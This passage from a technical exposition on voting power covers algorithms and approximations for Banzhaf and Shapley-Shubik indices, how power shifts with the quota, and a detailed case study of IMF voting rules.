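where $d_i$ is zero for negative totals. Working upwards from $x=0$ removes the member from the count without starting again. The member is critical at quota $q$ when the others' total lies between $q-w_i$ and $q-1$, so

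$$\eta_i(q) = \sum_{x=q-w_i}^{q-1} d_i(x).$$

For France at a quota of 12, the counts for totals 8 to 11 are 3, 3, 2 and 2. France is therefore critical in 10 of the 32 coalitions that include it, which is the 5/16 that Penrose's method gave.

The quota appears only in the last sum. If the program keeps running totals of $d_i$, each further quota costs one subtraction.

```
# w[1..n] = whole-number weights, C = their sum
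c[0] = 1;  c[1..C] = 0
for i = 1 to n
    for x = C down to w[i]
        c[x] = c[x] + c[x - w[i]]

for i = 1 to n
    for x = 0 to C                     # remove member i
        d[x] = c[x]
        if x >= w[i] then d[x] = d[x] - d[x - w[i]]
    D[0] = 0                           # D[x] = d[0] + ... + d[x-1]
    for x = 1 to C
        D[x] = D[x-1] + d[x-1]
    for q = 1 to C
        critical[i, q] = D[q] - D[max(q - w[i], 0)]
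```

In the first loop, $x$ must run downwards so that no member joins the same coalition twice. Dividing these counts in the usual way then gives the absolute measures and Banzhaf shares. The total work for all members and all quotas is proportional to $n \times C$.

For a single high quota, Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, shortens the calculation by counting downwards from the coalition of all members and stopping at the quota. At an 85% quota, this covers only the top 15% of possible vote totals. Kurz's program found the Banzhaf shares of all 188 IMF members, who have 3.6 million votes between them, in under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

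The counts can be enormous, since 188 members form about $4 \times 10^{56}$ coalitions. Ordinary floating-point numbers keep about 16 digits, and the subtractions that remove a member can wipe out the small counts near either end of the range. Languages with unlimited whole numbers, such as Python, avoid the problem but are somewhat slower. Kurz did the arithmetic three times, each time keeping only remainders after division by a different large prime, then rebuilt the exact numbers from the remainders. This was about six times faster than using a general-purpose library for long numbers.

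For Shapley-Shubik shares, the count must also record the size of each coalition. If $d_i(x,t)$ is the number of coalitions of $t$ other members with total $x$, then

$$\varphi_i(q) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!} \sum_{x=q-w_i}^{q-1} d_i(x,t).$$

At a quota of 11, Luxembourg is critical when the other members of a coalition have 10 votes in total. This requires two of the large states and one of the middle ones, which can happen in six ways. Each contributes 1/60 to Luxembourg's share, which is therefore 10%.

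Both the work and the memory grow by a factor of $n$. The IMF calculation took Kurz just under seven minutes. If memory runs out, the identity $\varphi_i(q)=\int_0^1\psi_i(q;p)\,dp$ avoids the need for the larger table. The integrand is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n-1$, so Gauss-Legendre integration, a standard weighted average over chosen points, gives the exact answer from about $n/2$ values of $p$. Each value needs only the simpler kind of table, with each member voting yes independently with probability $p$.

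### When the table is too big

For a company with 10,000 shareholders and a billion shares, the calculation would take ten trillion additions on numbers up to 10,000 binary digits long. Several other methods are worth considering at that size.

If many members have the same weight, it is enough to count how many members of each weight vote yes. A body of ten two-vote members and ten one-vote members has only $11 \times 11 = 121$ such combinations. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2008) shows that for a fixed number of distinct weights, the running time of the Banzhaf calculation grows only polynomially with the number of members, however large the weights are.

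*Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) gives a faster way to build the table when there are thousands of different weights. The method uses the fact that $c(x)$ is the coefficient of $z^x$ in the product of the terms $1+z^{w_j}$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and fast Fourier transforms turn the sum back into the product. Computing Banzhaf shares for all members at one quota then takes time of order $n+q\log q$, down from $nq$ with earlier methods. For Shapley-Shubik shares, the time falls from order $n^2q$ to $nq\log q$.

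The results are exact, but the speedup is modest for a body like the IMF. A factor of 188 in the running time falls to about 20, in a computation that already takes three seconds. The speedup is smaller for a scan of all quotas, because each distinct weight must still be removed from the whole table. These estimates assume that long numbers are as quick to add as short ones. Kakimura and Terai point out that without this assumption, the running times grow by a factor of $n$.

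Binary decision diagrams avoid a table of totals by taking the members in a fixed order and merging two partial coalitions whenever exactly the same additional members would make each one win. Bolus (2011), in *Power indices of simple games and vector-weighted majority games*, uses this method for ordinary weighted voting and for rules with several thresholds, such as one for votes and another for population. The table method can also handle such rules, but the table's size is then the product of the separate tables' sizes. According to *Problem Solving on Simple Games via Bdds*, the diagram for an IMF of 186 members has about 16 million nodes. A diagram is exact, but it describes the winning coalitions at only one quota, so each quota in a range needs a new diagram.

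When no exact method is feasible, Leech's approximation is usually the best choice for a body with a few large members and many small ones. It enumerates every combination of votes by the $m$ largest members and approximates the total vote of the rest with a normal curve. The table gives the errors for an IMF of 178 members at a simple majority, measured against the same method with $m=15$.

| Largest members treated exactly | Japan, absolute Banzhaf | United States, Banzhaf share | Japan, Shapley-Shubik |
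|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +35.1% | −17.3% | +1.9% |
| 1 | −3.5% | +3.3% | +0.1% |
| 5 | −0.4% | +0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The first row is inaccurate because a single bell curve cannot describe a total that shifts by 17.55 percentage points depending on how the United States votes. Raising $m$ does not always reduce the error. In Leech's second example, an artificial body of 100 members with very unequal weights, the error in the sixth-largest member's absolute measure was 25% with $m=0$, 6% with $m=1$, 23% with $m=4$ and 0.5% with $m=8$. It is safest to raise $m$ until the results have been stable for several steps. Both examples have quotas near half, and a normal curve is less accurate for a large supermajority.

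Random sampling is the easiest method to program and works for any voting rule. To estimate the Banzhaf measure, one repeatedly tosses a coin for each member and records how often each member is critical. The relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of critical cases found, so sampling needs many draws where critical cases are rare. Kurz's exact count for the IMF in February 2016 implies that only about one coalition in 87,000 wins at an 85% quota. Even a member with a veto is critical in about one draw in 43,500, so a relative standard error of 1% takes 435 million draws. For a member that is critical in a hundredth of the winning coalitions, it takes 43.5 billion. Biasing the coins so that the average yes vote equals the quota, and then correcting for the bias, avoids most of the wasted draws.

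Shapley-Shubik shares are easier to sample because every random ordering has a pivotal member, whatever the quota. With a million orderings, the standard error for a member with a 1% share is about a hundredth of that share. Very small shares remain difficult. Bachrach, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Characterization of Voting Power for Discrete Weight Distributions*, describe the index as easy to approximate by sampling, whereas Kakimura and Terai cite a proof that no fast method can approximate it within a constant factor unless P = NP. Both statements can hold because sampling limits the error in percentage points, and an estimate of zero for a member with a tiny share is close in percentage points but not within any constant factor of the true share.

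### Why a single quota can mislead

The following table gives the Council's Banzhaf shares at every quota above half of its 17 votes. Each cell lists the shares of one large state, one middle state and Luxembourg.

| Quota | Banzhaf share, % | Shapley-Shubik share, % |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 23.3, 10.0, 10.0 | 23.3, 10.0, 10.0 |
| 10 | 25.9, 11.1, 0 | 26.7, 10.0, 0 |
| 11 | 22.2, 11.1, 11.1 | 23.3, 10.0, 10.0 |
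| 12 | 23.8, 14.3, 0 | 23.3, 15.0, 0 |
| 13 | 22.2, 11.1, 11.1 | 21.7, 11.7, 11.7 |
| 14 | 27.3, 9.1, 0 | 30.0, 5.0, 0 |
| 15 | 22.2, 11.1, 11.1 | 26.7, 6.7, 6.7 |
| 16 | 20.0, 20.0, 0 | 20.0, 20.0, 0 |
| 17 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 |

Luxembourg is a dummy at every even quota and as powerful as Belgium at every odd one. The combined yes vote of the other five states is always even, so it can be exactly one vote short of the quota only if the quota is odd. Luxembourg's one vote then has the same effect as two votes would.

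An analyst who examined only the actual quota of 12 would conclude that one vote in 17 gave no power, and one who examined only 11 or 13 would conclude that it gave as much power as two votes. Luxembourg's absolute measure averages 1/17 over all 17 quotas, but it is zero at every even quota. A small change in the weights could break this pattern. If Belgium had had three votes, Luxembourg would have been critical at a quota of 12 whenever only Belgium and two large states voted with it.

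Every set of weights produces such jumps. When the quota rises from $q$ to $q+1$, the number of coalitions in which member $i$ is critical changes by $d_i(q)-d_i(q-w_i)$, the difference between two entries in the table. In a large body with varied weights, neighbouring entries are similar and the jumps are small at quotas near half the total weight. In a small body, or one whose weights share a common factor, the jumps can be as large as Luxembourg's.

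Shapley-Shubik shares also jump, especially near unanimity. Zick and colleagues drew weights between 1 and 40 for 20 members, 439 votes in all, and followed a member with 23 votes. Across the middle range of quotas, its power share stays near 5.2%, its share of the votes. Its power share is highest at a quota of 417, where it has a veto. It is lowest at 416, where the others have exactly enough votes to pass a proposal without it, while all the heavier members still have vetoes.

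A sensible precaution is to calculate the shares for every quota in a band around the proposed one, and again with the weights that the next revision might bring. If a member's share alternates between high and low values within the band, its share at any one quota depends mostly on which sums of weights happen to reach that quota.

### Averages over random weights

People often choose a quota before they know the weights, as when a company's founders write its rules before the shares change hands. Averaging over many possible sets of weights then shows how power generally varies with the quota, and it also smooths out the jumps.

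Boratyn and colleagues average over all divisions of the votes, treating each as equally likely. In a body of three, only the largest member's average power falls steadily as the quota rises. The second-largest member has 28% of the votes on average. Its average Banzhaf share rises from 8% just above a 50% quota to 40% at a quota of 87.2%, then falls to a third at unanimity. The smallest member has 11% of the votes on average. Its average share rises to 8.9% at a quota of 55.6%, falls to 5.6% at 72.2%, and then climbs to a third at unanimity. (The paper gives these two turning points but swaps the labels "minimum" and "maximum".) From simulations with up to nine members, they conjecture that the average share of the $k$-th largest member always has $k-1$ turning points between 50% and 100%. If so, a higher quota does not shift power steadily from large members to small ones, even on average.

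A different random model suits elections. Oren and colleagues, and Bachrach and colleagues in the later version of the same work, let each of $m$ voters pick one of $n$ parties at random, so each party gets about $m/n$ votes. Even with nearly equal weights, the parties' power can differ substantially at some quotas. With three parties of about 100 votes each and a quota of 150, any two can win together, so all three have the same power. At a quota of 100, the largest party can win alone, but the others may not be able to.

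The power shares are generally equal unless the quota is close to a multiple of $m/n$. For 30 parties and 8.1 million voters, the theorem in Bachrach and colleagues implies that all 30 Shapley-Shubik shares are equal with probability at least 99.98% if the quota is more than a tenth of an average party's vote away from every such multiple. The proof shows that swapping one party for another in a coalition never changes the outcome, so the Banzhaf shares are equal too.

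If the quota is a small multiple of $m/n$, the weakest party's expected Shapley-Shubik share is only about half of $1/n$. Quotas that low are rare, but quotas of $q$ and $C+1-q$ give every member the same power, so the same disparity appears just below unanimity. Near the middle of the range, the disparity fades as the number of parties grows.

Oren and colleagues show that if each party can expect less than half the votes of the next larger one, each party's total will very probably exceed the sum of all the smaller ones. Zuckerman and colleagues prove that when weights have this property, the second-lightest member has the same power as either the lightest or the third-lightest at every quota, so no quota can give all members different amounts of power.

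### How far a quota can move one member, and how hard it is to find

Zuckerman and colleagues also show that, with the $n$ members numbered from lightest to heaviest, changing the quota can alter the Shapley-Shubik share of member $i$ by at most $1/(n-i+1)$, or by at most $1-1/n$ for the heaviest member. This is because a member never has more power than a heavier one, and the shares of member $i$ and everyone heavier add up to at most 100%. The same argument applies to Banzhaf shares. Luxembourg's share changes by one sixth, the limit for the lightest of six members, when the quota goes from 16 to 17.

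The absolute Banzhaf measure has a different limit, because a member's chance of being critical can rise without anyone else's falling. For every member but the heaviest it is

$$\binom{n-i}{\lfloor (n-i)/2\rfloor}\Big/2^{\,n-i}.$$

In a body of ten members, the lightest member's absolute measure can change by up to 24.6 percentage points, and its share on either index by up to 10 points.

To test whether any quota makes a given member a dummy, we can sort the other members from lightest to heaviest and look for one that weighs more than the given member and all the members before it combined. A quota equal to that member's weight makes the given member a dummy, and so does the matching quota above half. If there is no such member, the given member has some power at every quota. Luxembourg is a dummy at a quota of 2, because Belgium's two votes exceed its one, and at the matching quota of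 $17+1-2=16$. With two votes, Luxembourg would have had some power at every quota.

Finding the worst quota for a member's Shapley-Shubik share is harder, and Zick and colleagues found no fast method that always works. They suggest trying two candidates. Expressed as high quotas, these are unanimity and the total weight minus the member's own weight. They tested these on 30-member bodies, using 100 random sets of weights from each of three distributions. For weights from a Poisson distribution, one of the two candidates was always the worst quota. For weights spread evenly between 1 and 40, neither candidate was the worst quota in many cases, but the better one came close on average. The total minus the member's own weight is usually the right choice for the lightest 70–80% of members, and unanimity is usually right for the rest.

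The quota that maximizes a member's Shapley-Shubik share is known, but Zick and colleagues prove that deciding whether the present quota gives the member an equally large share is coNP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, deciding which of two quotas gives a member more power is as hard as deciding which of two logical formulas has more solutions, even if the quotas differ by a single vote. This holds for both the Shapley-Shubik share and the absolute Banzhaf measure. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) and *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) prove that choosing which members to add or remove to change someone's power is harder still.

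These results apply to weights with very many digits and do little to stop someone from setting a quota to suit a particular member. For weights in the thousands or millions, the table of coalition counts gives that member's power at every quota at once.

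## A worked case: the International Monetary Fund

The IMF has 191 member countries. The United States has the largest share of the votes, 16.49%, and Japan is second with 6.14%. Each member appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, to the Board of Governors, which the IMF describes as its highest decision-making body.

Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account) of its subscription. Under rules that the IMF adopted in 2008, basic votes make up 5.502% of all votes. Tuvalu, the smallest member, has 1,477 votes, of which about 1,450 are basic votes. The United States has 831,394.

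The governors take ordinary decisions by a simple majority of the votes cast. Major decisions need 70% or 85% of all the votes in the IMF, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. According to a list from the IMF's legal department, decisions on the interest rate on SDRs and the suspension of voting rights require 70%, while new allocations of SDRs, the expulsion of a member and amendments to the Articles of Agreement, the founding treaty, require 85%. The Articles, as published by Justice Canada, also require 85% for any change in subscriptions, and so for almost any change in the weights.

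The governors leave most business to an Executive Board, many of whose directors cast the combined votes of a group of countries. Formal votes are rare in either body because the members prefer consensus. Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, argues that the voting rules still matter, because everyone knows how a vote would go and bargains accordingly.

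### The American veto and Keynes's objection

The high quota goes back to wartime negotiations between the United States and Britain. The American plan required four fifths of the votes for a few major decisions, so the United States, with about a third of the votes, could block any of them alone. The British wanted simple majorities. The Americans prevailed, and the original Articles, which GovInfo reproduces, set a four-fifths majority for any change in subscriptions. In 1969 the members raised this quota to 85% so that the United States could reduce its contribution without losing its veto. Blocking a decision that needs 85% now takes just over 15% of the votes.

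John Maynard Keynes, the economist who led the British delegation, told the House of Lords in May 1943 that a small group could also use the 80% rule against the United States. The gold-producing countries, for example, might stop it from raising the gold value of the dollar. He said the American proposals therefore involved "a somewhat greater surrender of national sovereignty than do our own". Two months later he wrote to the economist Jacob Viner that the rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it would increase American power to prevent them.

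The power indices for the IMF's first year support Keynes. Leech (1998), in *Power Relations in the International Monetary Fund*, calculated Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik shares for the 39 members of 1946, when the United States had 33.1% of the votes and the United Kingdom 15.8%. At a simple majority, the American Banzhaf share was 54.3% and the British share 5.6%. At the four-fifths quota, each was 13.4%. The American Shapley-Shubik share also fell, from 44.3% to 32.1%, while the British share rose from 12.6% to 21.1%. The United States would have had a veto at any quota above 67%, so raising the quota to 80% did not increase its ability to block proposals alone, but it allowed Britain and France, with 21.5% of the votes between them, to block American proposals.

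### Banzhaf shares at 50% and at 85%

In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Dóra Gréta Petróczy calculated exact Banzhaf shares for the current weights. The table gives a selection, from the largest member to the smallest.

| Member | Votes, % | Banzhaf share at a 50% quota, % | Change from 50% to 85%, points | Banzhaf share at an 85% quota, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
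| United States | 16.49 | 23.26 | −20.36 | 2.90 |
| Japan | 6.14 | 5.54 | −2.64 | 2.90 |
| China | 6.08 | 5.49 | −2.59 | 2.90 |
| Germany | 5.31 | 4.84 | −1.94 | 2.90 |
| France | 4.03 | 3.70 | −0.81 | 2.89 |
| Italy | 3.02 | 2.78 | +0.03 | 2.81 |
| India | 2.63 | 2.43 | +0.30 | 2.73 |
| Norway | 0.77 | 0.71 | +0.51 | 1.22 |
| Luxembourg | 0.29 | 0.27 | +0.21 | 0.48 |
| Tuvalu | 0.03 | 0.03 | +0.02 | 0.05 |

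At a simple majority, the United States' share of Banzhaf power is about 1.4 times its share of votes, and the other large members have somewhat smaller shares of power than of votes. Raising the quota to 85% moves about 29 percentage points of Banzhaf share from the six largest members (the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France and the United Kingdom) to the other 185. The United States loses 20 of these points and ends up level with Japan, which has little more than a third as many votes.

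The reason is that a winning coalition at 85% can leave out no more than 15% of the votes, so it can never leave out the United States. It could leave out Japan, but then the other members voting no must together hold less than 9%, which almost never happens if members vote by coin toss. Using the 1999 weights, Leech found that Japan was critical in 99.8% of winning coalitions. Norway's share in the table is 42% of the American share, and the United States is critical in every winning coalition, so Norway is critical in 42% of them. The tilting formula for high quotas, with the coins loaded so that the average yes vote is 85%, gives about 40% for Norway.

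These shares do not describe amendments to the Articles, because an amendment needs the approval of three fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes. Three fifths of 191 is 115. A short calculation shows that this second condition is a real obstacle. Member $i$ is critical in a fraction $2\omega_i/\omega - 1$ of the winning coalitions. Added over all $n$ members, these fractions come to $2m - n$, where $m$ is the average number of members in a winning coalition. A member with a veto is critical in all of them, so its Banzhaf share is

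$$\beta = \frac{1}{2m-n}.$$

With $n = 191$ and an American share of 2.90%, $m$ is about 113. A coalition with just enough votes for an amendment therefore often has too few members, so the small countries have more power over amendments than the last column of the table suggests.

### The quotas in between

For the years since 1946, Leech's calculation for the 178 members in 1999 is the fullest account of how the Banzhaf shares change. The United States then had 17.55% of the votes and Japan had 6.30%. The last column of the table shows the absolute Banzhaf measure of the United States.

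| Quota, % | United States, Banzhaf share, % | Japan, Banzhaf share, % | Chance that the United States decides, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.40 | 5.55 | 76 |
| 60 | 15.94 | 6.68 | 43 |
| 65 | 11.24 | 6.86 | 20 |
| 70 | 8.18 | 6.48 | 6 |
| 75 | 6.15 | 5.64 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 4.77 | 4.66 | 0.1 |
| 85 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 0.0025 |

The American share falls most steeply at quotas just above 50%, and at 70%, the quota for the IMF's intermediate class of decisions, it has fallen by two thirds. Leech concludes that the United States would gain influence if the IMF took every decision by simple majority. In Coleman's terms, the American power to initiate action falls from 76% at a simple majority to almost nothing at 85%, while its power to prevent action rises from 76% to 100%, so a government that mainly wanted to block decisions might still prefer the veto.

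As the quota rises from 50%, Japan's share rises to a peak near 65% and then falls. Since a quota of $q$ gives the same power as a quota of $1-q$, its curve from 0 to 100% has two humps, like the letter M, whereas the American curve has a single peak at 50%. Petróczy finds the M shape for all the other large members on the current weights. Norway and Luxembourg have it too, but their humps are farther from the middle. Iceland, with 0.09% of the votes, has a single peak close to unanimity, where its share exceeds the 0.52% that every member gets at 100%. The shares of Malawi, Djibouti and Timor-Leste stay close to zero over much of the range.

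Two effects produce these shapes. As the quota rises from 50%, the United States loses share, and the other members gain it roughly in proportion to their weights. At higher quotas, the general tendency of large bodies to move from proportional towards equal shares dominates. This limits the heaviest members first, so Japan's share starts to fall near 65%, Norway's at a higher quota, and Iceland's only when the quota is almost 100%.

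### The dominant-member approximation

The weight of the United States and the random variation in the other members' votes are enough to approximate the American figures closely. This calculation treats only the largest member exactly, which makes it the simplest version of Leech's approximation.

Let $w$ be the weight of the dominant member, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the others' total yes vote when they toss coins, and $d = q - \tfrac12$. The others' yes vote averages $(1-w)/2$, and the dominant member is critical when that vote lies between $q - w$ and $q$. With a normal curve for the others' vote, the probability of this is

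$$\psi_1 \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d+w/2}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d-w/2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A small member is critical when the rest of the body, the dominant member included, ends up just short of the quota. The dominant member votes yes half the time, and its vote shifts the total by $w$. The total yes vote therefore has a distribution with two humps, one centred at $\tfrac12 - \tfrac w2$ and the other at $\tfrac12 + \tfrac w2$. A small member's chance of being critical is its weight times the average height of the two humps at the quota. For all the small members together, who hold $1-w$ of the votes, the sum of these chances is

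$$\Psi \approx \frac{1-w}{2\sigma}\left[g\!\left(\frac{d+w/2}{\sigma}\right) + g\!\left(\frac{d-w/2}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

with $g$ for the standard normal density. The dominant member's Banzhaf share is $\psi_1/(\psi_1+\Psi)$.

In the current IMF, the United States has a weight $w$ of 16.49%. If each of the other members is equally likely to vote yes or no, their combined yes vote averages 41.8% of all votes. Its standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 7.1 percentage points, which is half the square root of the sum of their squared weights.

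- At a 50% quota, the United States decides the outcome if the others' yes vote is within 8.2 points of that average. This has a probability of 75%. The small members' chances add up to 2.4, so the American share is $0.75/(0.75+2.4)$, or about 24%. The exact figure is 23.26%.
- At 58%, the others' average of 41.8% is only just above the bottom of the American window, which runs from 41.5% to 58%. The United States decides half the time, the small members' chances add up to 2.5, and the American share is about 17%. The exact figure is 16.93%, which is close to the American share of the votes.
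- At 85%, the others' yes vote has to be at least 3.7 standard deviations above its average. The approximation gives a share of 4.1%, against an exact 2.90%.

On the 1999 weights, with $\sigma$ at about 7.3 points, the approximation gives the United States 26% of the power at a 50% quota, 16% at 60%, 11% at 65% and 8% at 70%, all within one point of Leech's figures. It is less reliable for the other large members. It divides the remaining power in proportion to weight, so it gives Japan 7% at an 85% quota, twice the true share. A designer should be able to use it to estimate the dominant member's share at quotas up to about 75%, but exact figures are better beyond that.

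The formula also shows how much the American share depends on the other members' weights. The combined vote of the other 190 members varies as much as that of 34 equal members would, because Japan, China, Germany, France and the United Kingdom hold so much of it. If all 190 had the same weight, $\sigma$ would be 3.0 points instead of 7.1, and the United States, still with 16.49% of the votes, would have a Banzhaf share of nearly 80% at a simple majority.

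Petróczy gives exact figures for a body of this kind with a 50% quota, in which one member has 20% of the votes and the rest split the other 80% equally.

| Number of small members | Large member's Banzhaf share, % | Normal approximation, % | Large member's Shapley-Shubik share, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.7 | 44 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 74.4 | 74 | 24.8 |
| 150 | 91.1 | 92 | 24.5 |
| 200 | 97.7 | 98 | 24.9 |

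The small members' coin tosses cancel out, as they did for the 2,662 one-vote members in the earlier example, so their yes votes total close to 40% of all votes. The large member's Banzhaf share therefore tends to 100%, while its Shapley-Shubik share stays near 25%.

The same cancelling makes the large member's Banzhaf share collapse at a higher quota. If the large member has 20% of the votes and the others' yes vote is always close to 40%, it can bring the total to 60% but no further. As the number of small members grows, its Banzhaf share tends to 100% at any quota between 50% and 60%, and to zero at any quota above 60%. With 200 small members, raising the quota from 50% to 70% cuts the share from 98% to about 2%. In general, the drop for a large member with weight $w$ comes at a quota of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac w2$, which is 58.2% for the United States in the IMF. The other large members' votes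 vary enough to make the drop gradual, so the American share declines steadily as the quota rises from 50% to 70% instead of vanishing at 58%.

### The Shapley-Shubik share of one large member

Shapiro and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games, I*, showed that when a block of votes breaks up into ever smaller pieces, the Shapley-Shubik shares of the remaining members converge to a limit, and they gave an explicit formula for it. With a single large member, the limit follows from a short argument.

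Suppose that members join a coalition one by one, each at a random time between 0 and 1. If the small members are very many and very small, then at time $t$ almost exactly a fraction $t$ of them have joined, and they bring $t(1-w)$ of all votes. The large member is pivotal if it joins when this total is at least $q-w$ and still below $q$. These times make up an interval of length

$$\frac{w}{1-w},$$

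and since all joining times are equally likely, this is also the large member's Shapley-Shubik share. The quota has dropped out. It only decides where the interval lies, as long as the whole interval fits between 0 and 1, which requires a quota between $w$ and $1-w$. Above $1-w$ the large member has a veto, the end of the interval runs past 1, and the share is the part that remains:

$$1-\frac{q-w}{1-w} = \frac{1-q}{1-w}.$$

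For the United States, the first formula gives a Shapley-Shubik index of 19.7% at every quota from 16.49% to 83.51%, and the second gives 18.0% at 85%. Raising the quota from a simple majority to 85% therefore lowers the US Shapley-Shubik index only slightly, but it cuts the US Banzhaf share by seven eighths.

Exact calculations for other years come close to these limits. The table lists them beside the Banzhaf shares, all for the Board of Governors. The 1996 figures are from Leech's 1998 paper, and the 2015 and 2016 figures are from Kurz.

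| Weights | US votes, % | US Banzhaf share at 50% and 85%, % | US Shapley-Shubik share at 50% and 85%, % | Formula at 50% and 85%, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 17.78 | 27.00, 3.12 | 21.02, 19.06 | 21.6, 18.2 |
| July 2015 | 16.74 | 24.26, 2.85 | 19.53, 18.93 | 20.1, 18.0 |
| February 2016 | 23.26 | 45.41, 3.20 | 29.31, 20.55 | 30.3, 19.5 |

The formulas are off by up to about one point because Japan, Germany and the other big contributors are far from tiny. On the 2015 weights, raising the quota from 50% to 85% moves 29 percentage points of Banzhaf share between members, but less than one point of Shapley-Shubik share. The gap between the two indices, summed over all 188 members, grows from 9.5 points at 50% to 54.3 points at 85%.

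The weights of February 2016 were temporary. An increase in subscriptions had taken effect in late January, and the United States and Japan had their new votes while many other members, including China, did not. This raised the American share of the votes to 23.26%. Kurz remarks that American dominance had grown since 2015, but also that the weights would change as members paid, and the American share has since gone back to 16.49%. The temporary rise of 6.5 points almost doubled the American Banzhaf share at a simple majority, from 24% to 45% (the normal approximation gives 47%), but made almost no difference to it at a quota of 85%.

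By February 2016 the United States' Shapley-Shubik share had also become sensitive to the quota, at 29.3% under a simple majority and 20.6% under an 85% quota. With 23.26% of the votes, the United States had a veto at every quota above 76.7%, so raising the quota further only made it easier for other members to block proposals too. The same happened in 1946, when the American veto began at 67% and the quota was 80%.

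The Executive Board shows how Banzhaf power shares change as the quota rises from 50% to 100%. Leech's 1998 paper gives both indices for the 24 directors of 1996, when the American director had 17.78% of the votes and would have had a veto at any quota above about 82%.

| Quota, % | US Banzhaf share, % | US Shapley-Shubik share, % | Formula, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.28 | 21.33 | 21.6 |
| 60 | 17.48 | 21.15 | 21.6 |
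| 70 | 10.94 | 20.91 | 21.6 |
| 80 | 7.34 | 20.31 | 21.6 |
| 85 | 6.20 | 18.60 | 18.2 |
| 90 | 5.32 | 12.75 | 12.2 |
| 95 | 4.57 | 6.92 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 0 |

As the quota rises from 50% to 80%, the American director's Shapley-Shubik share falls by one point and the Banzhaf share by 16. From 85% to 95%, the Shapley-Shubik share falls by almost 12 points and the Banzhaf share by less than two. Raising the IMF's quota from 85% to 90% would change the Banzhaf share less than the Shapley-Shubik share. The formula works well even with only 23 other directors, but it fails at unanimity, where each of the 24 has one twenty-fourth of the power.

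### A second large member

The results so far assume that no other member rivals the United States in size. Leech (1998) also calculated what would have happened in 1996 if the 15 countries then in the European Union had voted as a single bloc with 28.84% of the votes. At a simple majority, the bloc's Banzhaf share would have been 39.7%, and the American share would have fallen from 27.0% to 5.9%, even though the United States would still have had 17.78% of the votes. The American Shapley-Shubik share would have fallen much less, from 21.0% to 16.0%.

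Dubey and Shapley's 1979 theorem explains the Banzhaf result. When the small members are numerous and tiny, their votes split evenly, and the large members play a smaller game among themselves with a quota of $q - \alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the small members' combined weight. Here $\alpha$ is 53.38%, so the reduced quota is 23.3% of all votes. The European bloc meets this quota alone and the United States does not, so the United States would be a dummy in the limit. The real IMF is well short of that limit because members such as Japan and Saudi Arabia are big enough to upset the even split, and the United States keeps a Banzhaf share of 5.9%.

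For the Shapley-Shubik index, Leech's 2010 paper on large voting bodies derives the limit for two large members from Shapiro and Shapley's formula:

$$\varphi_1 = \frac{w_1}{\alpha}\left(1-\frac{w_2}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \varphi_2 = \frac{w_2}{\alpha}\left(1-\frac{w_1}{\alpha}\right).$$

This estimate gives 36.0% for the bloc and 15.3% for the United States, compared with calculated shares of 36.0% and 16.0%. It holds when the two large members together can neither pass nor block a proposal.

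In 1946 Britain was the second-largest member, with 15.8% of the votes, but its Banzhaf share at a simple majority was only 5.6%, less than half its share of the votes. This was because the United States had twice as many votes and the other members' votes were too evenly divided for Britain's to be decisive often. France, with 5.7% of the votes, had a Banzhaf share of 4.4%.

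## Choosing a quota that keeps power close to weight

Members of a weighted voting body often refuse to reopen weights they settled after long bargaining. A reformer who wants each member's power to match its weight can then adjust only the quota. In the IMF, the US Banzhaf share is far above the US weight at a 50% quota and far below it at 85%, so the two must match somewhere in between. The other members' shares match their weights at nearly the same quota.

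In *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2006) gave each of the EU's then 25 member states a weight proportional to the square root of its population, and calculated the ratio of Banzhaf share to weight at every quota. At a quota of 62%, the ratios were nearly equal, so each state's share of power nearly matched its share of the weight. They then drew a hundred random sets of populations for imaginary unions of various sizes and found such a quota every time. The average quota fell from 66.0% with 10 members to 61.4% with 26.

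### One standard deviation above half

In 2006 they located the quota numerically. A year later, Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, gave a formula for any set of weights:

$$q^* = \tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}\right).$$

The square root in the formula equals $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total yes vote when each member votes by tossing a fair coin. The formula therefore sets the quota at $\tfrac12+\sigma$, where the correction that makes Banzhaf shares differ from weights is zero.

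The normal curve has its inflection point there, where it changes from bending downwards to bending upwards, so for a short stretch it is almost a straight line. A member's chance of being critical is the area under the curve over a window as wide as its weight. Under a straight line, that area is proportional to the window's width if all the windows have the same centre. Słomczyński and Życzkowski credit the idea of using the inflection point to Feix and colleagues.

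Moving the quota from 50% to $q^*$ brings power much closer to weight for members of moderate size. Let $v_i = w_i/\sqrt{\sum w_j^2}$. Expanding the normal approximation shows that at a 50% quota, a member's power per vote exceeds that of a very small member by a fraction of about $v_i^2/3$. At $q^*$ it falls short by a fraction of only about $v_i^4/10$. In an EU of 27 with square-root weights, Germany's $v$ is 0.41, so its discrepancy shrinks from about 6% to 0.3%.

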